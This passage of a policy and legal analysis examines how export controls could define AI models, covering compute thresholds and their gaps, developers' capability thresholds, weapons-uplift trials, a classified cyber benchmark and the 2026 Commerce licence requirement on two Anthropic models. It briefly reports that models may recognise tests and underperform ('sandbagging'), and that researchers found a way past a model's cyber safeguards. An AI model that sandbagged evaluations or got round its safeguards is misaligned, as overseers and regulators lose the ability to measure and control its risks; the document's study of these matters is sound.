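Many useful biological tools took less compute to train than even the biological threshold. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that transformed protein structure prediction, took about 3 × 10^21 operations, a thirtieth of that threshold. Larger models have since exceeded it. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 operations. This is 22 times the biological threshold but below every general threshold in the table.

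Evo 2 also shows why a model's size is a poor guide to its risk in this field. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants to reduce the risk of misuse. A much smaller model trained on those genomes might deserve more attention. Lowering the threshold to cover such a model would also cover many academic laboratories, whose models mostly have ordinary medical uses. A rule for this field therefore probably has to consider training data too.

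Since the order was revoked, American thresholds have excluded biological models by definition, regardless of their compute. New York defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a model that only designs proteins does not qualify however long it is trained. The EU's presumption likewise applies only to general-purpose models. The word "mainly" in the American order would have caused a different problem, because a developer could train a single model on both text and sequences and dispute which was the larger part.

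### Four gaps in the count

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that can improve a model or save compute without showing up fully in the compute figure that the law uses. Developers have good commercial reasons to use all four, so using them is not a sign of evasion.

Fine-tuning is the most familiar way to improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler report that such improvements can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26. Yet the improvements usually took about 1 percent of the original compute, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case Heim and Koessler knew of. The EU and New York count these operations toward a model's total, but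 the addition is seldom enough to move it over the threshold.

For that reason, Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the main run. They add that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and that remeasuring it each time would be impractical. Their figures date from 2024, and reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training for models that reason at length before answering. Counting only the main run could therefore miss a substantial share of the training compute for those models, so the broader EU and New York definitions now look like the safer choice.

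A developer can also train a new model on the output of a more capable one. This method, called distillation, gives the new model some of the other's abilities with much less compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had fine-tuned several small models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model, and that they rivalled much larger systems on mathematics problems. The EU counts the compute used to generate such examples toward the new model's total, but not the far larger amount used to train the original model, which another company may have developed.

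New York's first text covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million, regardless of the number of operations. The 2026 text dropped that clause. A money threshold has its own weakness, since $5 million buys more operations every year, but the clause at least linked a distilled model to the frontier model it came from. Without it, a company could use a thousandth of the compute to distil a frontier model into one with most of the same abilities, and the new model would fall outside the definition.

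In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, enlarges it, for example by copying some of its layers, and continues training. This takes less compute than training the large model from scratch. Suppose the small model took 2 × 10^24 operations and the enlarged one another 8.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above the EU threshold, but a developer that reported only the final run would be below it. Clear counting rules can close this gap more easily than the other gaps, at least if the same company does both stages and keeps its records.

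The remaining gap in these thresholds is inference compute, the operations a model performs each time someone uses it. A model that reasons at length, or tries many answers and picks the best, can outperform a larger model that answers immediately. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the threshold rules and found that "none attaches an obligation to inference".

A definition of a controlled model cannot easily account for the computing used to run it, because that amount is not a property of the weights. A buyer can run the same weights on a question for a second on one computer or for a day on a thousand, and the developer that exports them cannot know which the buyer will choose. Controls on hardware are better suited to limiting this use. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its rule on remote access by citing the danger that foreign companies would use rented chips to run advanced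 models as well as to train them.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that these weaknesses matter much less if the threshold only selects models for a closer look. A first filter has to be easy to apply and give an early answer, and they find that the alternatives to compute do not meet these requirements. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists, and requiring them for every model would defeat the purpose of a filter. The number of users is unknown until after release. They conclude that compute is the best available measure for the first step, and that evaluations should then determine which safeguards a model needs.

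They also argue that a compute threshold is difficult to evade, because a developer who trains with less compute generally gets a less capable and so less risky model. This is true if the developer changes nothing else, but distillation and longer inference can make up for less training compute, so the argument is weaker than it was in 2024.

Caputo doubts that the compute threshold would serve only as a filter. The EU's other routes to designation depend on officials knowing which models to examine, and their resources are limited. He therefore expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests. When he wrote, several developers were reportedly disappointed with the results of their largest training runs, and he expected more companies to reach the frontier by other means. His objection holds even if large runs still produce better models, provided that some capable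 models come from developers the regulator is not watching.

Gupta and Reddie's reply is more political. They contend that US officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, so compute gradually became the objective instead of an indicator. When the Commerce Department withdrew the Diffusion Rule, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy but did not discuss whether the weapons risks had changed. They argue that because the harm was undefined, the government did not have to produce any evidence before reversing the policy. They would define AI weaponisation by intended use or demonstrated capability, and test for it with regularly updated benchmarks.

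The argument for using compute as a filter supports the reporting laws better than it supports the Diffusion Rule. A developer whose harmless model exceeds New York's threshold has to file some paperwork. Under the Diffusion Rule, an application to export the same model to most of the world would have faced a presumption of denial because of its training compute, which Heim and Koessler say should not alone decide such measures. A licensing officer could have considered the model's actual capabilities, but the rule set no standard for assessing them.

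The EU partly addresses dangerous models below its compute threshold by letting the Commission designate them. New York's definition has no equivalent, so a model trained with less than 10^26 operations stays outside it regardless of its test results. The state office that will administer the Act must recommend any updates in an annual report, the first due in 2028.

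## Defining an AI model by what tests show it can do

New York will require large developers to explain how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which the leading companies already do in voluntary policies. These policies set out how much a model could help someone make a weapon before it needs stronger protection. Such a threshold is a capability-based definition, and finding out whether a model has crossed it is much harder than counting operations.

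### The parts of a threshold

A capability threshold for weapons specifies a harm, the people a model might help to cause it, and a baseline of what those people could do without the model. Researchers call the improvement over the baseline "uplift". Without a baseline, the threshold would also cover chemistry textbooks. The developer then needs to define which test result counts as crossing the threshold.

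The main examples of capability-based definitions are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI was still applying its 2025 framework in August 2026.

| Developer | Help for people with limited skills or resources | Help for experts | Baseline | Nuclear weapons |
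|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for new weapons | The best AI models of 2023, stated for the expert threshold | No separate threshold |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating known chemical or biological threats | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the technical work without people | Tools available in 2021, stated for the novice threshold | A research topic with no threshold yet |
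| Google | Uplift for "low to medium resourced actors" that causes additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No separate threshold | No generative AI | Covered by the same threshold |

Anthropic calls its thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. For CB-2, it describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would have to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and the resulting weapon could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google has added a lower level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

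The choice of baseline can change whether a model meets a capability threshold. If a new model gives novices a lot of help but a free open-weight model already gives them just as much, the new model provides large uplift over the tools of 2021 and almost none over what anyone can download today. A fixed baseline prevents the threshold from drifting upwards as each developer matches the last, while a current baseline works like the foreign availability test in export control. Google uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has reached a capability level, but it may consider rivals' weaker safeguards when deciding whether to release the model. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its oversight trust if a comparison of this kind plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

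None of the thresholds includes a score. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one. Google sets "alert thresholds", based partly on test results, that prompt a closer look. It says its assessments will often be partly subjective. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards to the company's leadership. All three companies therefore use measurements to inform decisions that people make. Two competent exporters applying the same wording to the same model could easily disagree.

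### Models that developers could not rule out

Developers seldom announce that a model has definitely crossed a threshold. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its then-current threshold for weapons uplift, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its upcoming models to reach the "High" level. In July 2025, OpenAI took the same precautionary approach with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice.

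Anthropic has since treated several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as having CB-1 capabilities. It concluded that neither had crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

Google did not treat Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as having reached the company's critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* says the company chose its weapons scenarios using published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

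"We cannot rule it out" is a sensible standard for a developer that responds by adding filters. It would be demanding in an export control, because an uncertain result would be enough to require a licence. It also distinguishes less between models as they improve, and it covers every frontier model once developers cannot rule out CB-1 for any of them.

### Question sets and expert ratings

The most detailed recent evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. One of the tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions, including images, from the research groups SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Human experts averaged 0.221 on it, while Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58.

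Question sets are easy to repeat and give every model the same test. But answering a question about an experiment is easier than carrying one out, and scores also depend on the software that administers the test. When Anthropic updated that software, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55. The company doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but a law with a threshold of 0.57 would have covered Opus 5 and not Mythos 5 under the old version, and the reverse under the new one.

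Anthropic also used two longer virology tasks, on which it considers a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. In a third test, models had to design DNA fragments that would pass commercial screening, and Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to retire this test because the automatic grading can reject valid answers and accept designs that would not work.

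For CB-2, the company relied mainly on experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. Biologists gave it a median of 2. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, planned too optimistically and made errors that only experts would notice.

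Another exercise was less reassuring. Five teams, each with a PhD biologist and someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists', and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests that a model can make up for much of a generalist's lack of specialist knowledge, at least when the product is a written plan.

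*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. It objects that the finding may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry, and that Anthropic reported no independent check of its chemical and biological assessment. Replacing one of three raters could noticeably change the result. A company can tolerate that in an internal review, but an exporter facing penalties would want a more repeatable assessment.

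### Trials with and without AI

Question sets test the model alone. To measure uplift, researchers must compare people who use the model with similar people who do not. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants, none of them experts in the relevant field. Each participant received a fictional scenario in one of the four areas and wrote a plan. The nuclear scenario involved smuggling material, not building a bomb.

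The researchers divided the participants into three groups:

- One group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second.
- Another planned only without it, using an ordinary search engine.
- The last had the model from the start.

This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Specialists who did not know which plans had involved AI rated each plan four to six times.

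The researchers decided in advance that the model would count as providing "material" uplift in a field if at least one rating improved by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, for both new and revised plans. A tenth of the 11-point accuracy scale is one point, so a rise from 4.0 to 4.8 would not count, but a rise from 4.0 to 5.1 could.

Only the radiological plans met the rule. Yet raters judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 19 percent of biological cases, 26 percent of nuclear cases and more than two-thirds of chemical and radiological cases. A model can evidently give expert-level instruction without much improving what a novice produces, so a threshold based on the quality of its answers would cover more models than one based on uplift.

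The rule's minimum size for an increase is also debatable. Suppose raters thought a plan had a 2 percent chance of success without AI and an 8 percent chance with it. The chance would have quadrupled, but the increase would not count because it is only six points on a 100-point scale. Ignoring small changes makes sense when ratings are imprecise. But for an event that could kill thousands of people, a fourfold increase from a low starting point may be what a government most wants to know about.

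Nobody carried out the plans, so these ratings are experts' predictions. Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier RAND Corporation trial of models from summer 2023, which found no significant difference between teams with and without AI. The trial had only 15 teams, too few to detect a modest effect.

Laboratory trials use harmless materials to test skills closer to the practical ones that a weapons programme needs. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos in which staff with no laboratory experience tried to make common bacteria produce a marker molecule. *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology* (2026) reports a larger trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of virology-related tasks between June and August 2025. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core series, compared with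 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant.

That result leaves open whether the models helped. AI multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 runs from a moderate hindrance to more than twice the success rate. The result was much clearer for computer-based work. In *LLM novice uplift on dual-use, in silico biology tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting everything they could from them.

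The trials suggest that AI helped novices with knowledge and analysis well before it clearly helped them at the laboratory bench. They cannot establish whether this is still true of current models, because the models in the 2025 trial are well over a year old. A developer that releases a model every few months cannot wait for a summer of laboratory work and analysis, so an export licence decision for a new model would have to rely on faster tests or on trials of its predecessors.

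### A classified benchmark for cyber capability

The US government now has its own capability threshold, which covers cyber attacks rather than weapons of mass destruction. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model" (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, makes each designation after consulting other officials.

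The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The next step is a limited release to "trusted partners" that the government helps to select. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

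Some commentators welcomed the order as a measured response. Because it regulates by capability, a developer with an efficient training method cannot avoid scrutiny by staying under a compute threshold. Keeping the benchmark secret also has practical advantages. A good cyber benchmark may contain unpatched weaknesses in real software, and a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do well or badly on them. The government can also make the benchmark harder without publishing a new rule each time.

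The main objection is that a developer cannot read the threshold, so it cannot work out in advance whether its next model will be covered or plan its release accordingly. It also cannot easily show that officials made a mistake or check that they tested a competitor's model the same way. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider obtaining security clearances, which is easier for a large American company than for a small or foreign one. They also warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or trusted-partner status. Other critics think a voluntary system is too weak for the threat, or fear that it will lead to compulsory regulation.

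A secret threshold provides no legal certainty, but the formal consequence of crossing this one is mild. A mistaken designation might delay a willing developer by 30 days. The objections would be much more serious if officials used the same secret result to decide whether a company could export a model. Officials have separate powers to restrict exports, as the Commerce Department showed with its letter to Anthropic ten days after the order.

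Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release by agreement with developers. Government testers have some advantages over companies, because they can compare several developers' models by the same method and may have access to classified information about real threats. Such access matters most for nuclear weapons, where OpenAI cites the difficulty of handling classified information. But outside testers have to finish their work within the access period and depend on the developer to provide a suitable version of the model.

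### Why the same model gives different results

Export controls cover a nucleic acid synthesizer if its maker designed it to produce strands above a set length. The manufacturer can state the machine's maximum length before the sale, and a customer cannot raise it by writing better instructions. An AI model's test results, by contrast, depend on how hard the testers try and what they let the model use.

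In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to predict how RNA sequences would perform and design better ones. The 57 human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it, while each model had two hours of computer time and up to one million tokens. According to the outside review of Mythos 5.1, the people had an estimated two to ten times the resources, and the test may have understated the model's ability. In a second version, Anthropic gave the models 24 hours, two million tokens and graded reports from eight earlier attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure with its weights unchanged. Because several conditions changed at once, the test does not show how much of the gain came from the extra computing.

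A customer who receives the weights can keep working on them after an official has approved the sale. Better software around the model, access to scientific databases or more computing could take it past a level it did not reach in testing. A law can standardise the test, as the Australia Group did for gas monitors by defining the detection limit, but it cannot make the buyer use the model only under test conditions.

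Safeguards raise the question of whether the controlled item is the model's weights or the product with its safeguards in place. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers and Fable 5.1, which has the same weights but more restrictions, to the public. Their predecessor, Fable 5, blocked almost all biology queries when it went on sale. A tester who used only the public version might conclude that the model offered little help with biology. That could be right for a customer who buys access over the internet, as long as the blocks work, but it would be wrong for one who receives the weights and can remove the safeguards.

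Even online, the blocks work only if the developer keeps them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month lapse.

Testers therefore try to measure a version without safeguards, but that version is not quite the same as the final model. For most of its human-run tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier version trained to help even with harmful requests. This version still occasionally refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspects that some of its scientific weaknesses were worse than the final model's. These problems reduced Anthropic's confidence in its assessment.

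Unlike a chemical sample, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI calls a model's ability and tendency to perform differently in an evaluation than in real use "sandbagging". It plans to respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Anthropic also expects that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not bring it out.

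Test results also arrive late. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

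A control that begins only with a test result would not cover the months before testing, when foreign employees may already be working with the model and thieves can copy it. The delay need not matter much for an ordinary export, because a developer could test the finished weights before sending them abroad.

### Export law and the people who run the tests

American export controls can make these tests harder to run. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that evaluators' questions and a model's answers may contain controlled information about pathogens or toxins. Sharing that information with a foreign colleague in the same California office can be a deemed export. Licences can take a month or more, while developers often want to finish testing within weeks.

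Two sets of rules may apply. The Commerce Department's regulations cover dual-use biology and require no licence to share certain information with people from Australia Group countries. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover agents specially designed or modified for military use, and require authorisation to share information about them with almost any foreign person. An American company could therefore often discuss a dual-use pathogen with a Canadian virologist without a licence, but might need one for a Brazilian virologist, because Brazil is outside the Australia Group. The company would need authorisation to discuss a militarised agent with either of them.

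The exemptions for public information do not usually cover a company's confidential test results. A model trained only on public documents can also combine them into new information, which may be controlled. Evaluators may not know which rules apply to an answer until the model has given it.

Another provision forbids Americans to do anything they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that honest safety testing should not count as such assistance, but without official guidance some researchers may avoid the most useful questions. A company can limit its team to US citizens, but this excludes many of the leading specialists. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

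Bloomfield and colleagues recommend clear guidance, faster reviews and a narrow exemption for approved organisations. The exemption could be limited to people from low-risk countries and could require screening, record-keeping and audits. In the meantime, both departments can already grant authorisations that last several years and cover repeated exchanges with named people.

They want to keep the underlying control because it also gives developers a reason to test. If a public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, the developer may be responsible for an unlicensed export. A company that skips testing to avoid breaking the rules in its own office could therefore later break them on a much larger scale.

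## The June 2026 licence requirement on two AI models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), describes this as the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The requirement lasted 18 days and was based on officials' view of what the models could do, rather than on a compute threshold or an entry on a control list.

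### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent his letter three days later. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that it required a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. In export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the US. The requirement therefore covered a French bank,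 a Canadian on a student visa in Boston and some of Anthropic's own engineers.

Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter, but officials reportedly acted because Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse.

American customers were allowed to keep using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Lutnick wanted applications for "individually-validated" licences, which suit a manufacturer with a few dozen foreign buyers but were impractical for a service that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

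On 26 June, Lutnick first relaxed the requirement, lifting it on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction, so for four days selected organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the public could not use the one with more. This makes sense if officials were more worried about unknown users than about the model itself.

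Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. Cyber Security News reports that, in its withdrawal letter, Commerce relied on Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving the models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce may reimpose the requirement if Anthropic fails to meet these commitments or if circumstances change.

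Anthropic's own announcement set out four undertakings:

- It will give government testers early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious ways round its safeguards and share the fixes for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

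It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases, but blocks more harmless coding requests as well. The filter deals with the reported problem, while the other commitments go much further because they apply to models that did not exist when Lutnick wrote his letter. A condition on an ordinary export licence normally concerns the item in the application.

### The two legal grounds

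Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for the letter, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations.

Section 4817, in the text FindLaw reproduces, requires the president to lead a regular process across government departments to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Participants must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. The process must include a period for public comment. Commerce then places controls on the technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and may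 begin with an interim control, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence.

The statute therefore expressly allows letters like the one Anthropic received, but only for technology identified through the process. This is a serious problem for the government unless it can point to an earlier identification that covers these models.

Section 744.22, by contrast, restricts exports that would help the military intelligence services of certain countries. In the version last updated in February 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds two country groups. The organisations it lists include Russia's GRU and Iran's Revolutionary Guard intelligence organisation. Under paragraph (b), officials may require a licence for "specific exports" of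 any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that it will be used in, or diverted to, a military-intelligence end use in those countries, or that it will reach one of their military-intelligence services.

This ground does not require anyone to identify the item as an emerging technology first, so it avoids the problem with section 4817. But it does require a connection to particular countries, which section 4817 does not, although Commerce must consider destinations and end users when it decides how strict a control under that section should be. Citing both grounds in one letter does not obviously remove either defect.

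Section 744.22 also carries a presumption of denial. If officials had applied it as written, a Canadian hospital that wanted Fable 5 would have faced a likely refusal. Applicants under the section must also describe any military-intelligence use they know of.

### Whether a model is technology

Commerce can control only items subject to its regulations. Intangible items of this kind are normally software or "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Mayer Brown note that Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 supplied such information. The definition of "technology" does include the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, long before companies sold language models.

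Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that officials might have meant to control: the model's weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, and any use of the running model.

The weights fit export law best, because sending the files to a server in another country would be an export in the ordinary sense. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could have barred some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

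A control on dangerous content would be narrower, and would rest on the fact that a model's answer can contain controlled technology. A Brazilian customer might need a licence to obtain restricted technical data from the model, but would not need one to check a spreadsheet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this theory but points out that Lutnick's letter names the models, not any type of answer. The letter also does not identify which controlled items the answers might help someone develop.

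That leaves use of the running model, which is what the letter restricted in practice and where the legal basis is weakest.

### Whether hosted access is an export

A customer using a hosted model sends a question to the developer's server and receives an answer, while the model stays on the server. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, so the dispute is partly about whether answering a question "releases" the model.

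The Bureau of Industry and Security had addressed similar questions about cloud computing three times. In its 2009 opinion, it said that providing computing power through the cloud falls outside the export regulations because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. It added that the provider does not have to ask about a customer's nationality. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), the Bureau found in its 2011 opinion that a cloud provider's foreign administrators could maintain its systems without a deemed export licence.

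The closest precedent is the third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It concerned customers who used all the features of a program on a remote server without downloading it. The Bureau concluded that this involved no export of software, even if the foreign user was a government and the program contained encryption that would have needed a licence for that user. The facts look much the same if the program is Fable 5. All three opinions appear in the Bureau's public list, *Advisory Opinions*.

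The opinions leave the government some room to apply controls. The 2014 text allows that "there may be export of technology" when a remote program sends back its results, and the 2009 text treats technical data that a provider transmits as potentially controlled. The services also differ. In 2009 the customer brought its own data and chose what to run, and the provider could not see the application, whereas an AI developer supplies the capability that makes the service valuable. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the problem as access to capability crossing borders while the technology stays in the country.

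Commerce could also argue that giving a rival access to a model is close to handing it over if the rival can use distillation to reproduce much of the model. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese companies use distillation to extract its models' abilities.

The Harvard Law Review essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Giving a foreign person inside the United States a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it. The Bureau also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. The analogy is imperfect because a distiller wants the model's abilities and does not need to recover its weights, but it shows that the existing rules do not treat the possibility of laborious copying as a transfer.

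In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would address the same gap by extending export controls to foreign remote access to controlled American technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce needs additional authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already claims.

Under the published rules and opinions, hosted access is probably not an export in itself, although a particular answer can be. That distinction would have supported controls on certain kinds of output, or on known foreign users who sought such output, but not on every question from every foreign person. American sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, but under a different statute, and the Harvard Law Review essay expresses doubt that Commerce can claim the same broad authority.

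Two other arguments against the control concern publication. The first is that the export regulations exempt software that its owner has widely disseminated, and Fable 5 might qualify because it has hundreds of millions of users. This is in tension with the argument that access releases nothing. If users never receive the model, it is hard to say that Anthropic disseminated it to them.

The other argument relies on the Berman Amendment, a law that protects trade in "informational materials". The essay treats it as a limit on sanctions that has no equivalent in the export regulations. But section 4817 bars Commerce from using that section to control technology described in the statute that contains the amendment. If a court decided that a model or its answers were informational materials, the decision would therefore directly undermine one of Lutnick's two grounds.

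### A worldwide rule from a country-specific provision

Under section 744.22(b), a risk of diversion is enough to justify a licence requirement, even if the item is not exported to one of the named countries. An intelligence service in a named country could open an account through a company in Singapore or hire someone in Toronto. A government lawyer could therefore defend a licence requirement for some customers in friendly countries.

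This reasoning is much harder to extend to every foreign person in the world. The provision refers to "specific exports", but the letter covered every export of the models. The lack of an exception for Anthropic's foreign employees was especially hard to justify, because the company knew who they were and could have screened them individually. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but call the worldwide requirement "without precedent".

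Commerce has fairly regularly used "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that those letters concerned specific customers. The Anthropic letter was also an "is informed" letter, but it did not identify a customer.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

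An administration official told Axios on 12 June that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release but that the company had not (*Scoop*, 2026). The official said the models had to remain locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, similarly said that officials had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model and had used export law as a last resort.

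Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the fullest official defence at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the control had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because these letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

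Kessler's answer concerns how officials issue letters and review licences. It does not settle whether they could use section 4817, which requires an interagency process earlier, when the technology is being identified. His answer is a better defence of the letter under section 744.22.

Anthropic complied but disputed the evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness and that a standard this strict would stop nearly all new frontier releases. Anthropic later reported that every result in Amazon's report could be reproduced with other models, some of them much less capable. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

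Both sides had reasons to describe the problem as they did, and the public record does not resolve their disagreement. Kessler referred questions about technical analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic says researchers from that body tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both sides could be right, since strong safeguards may still leave a risk that officials consider unacceptable. Without a published assessment, outsiders cannot tell what risk threshold the government applied.

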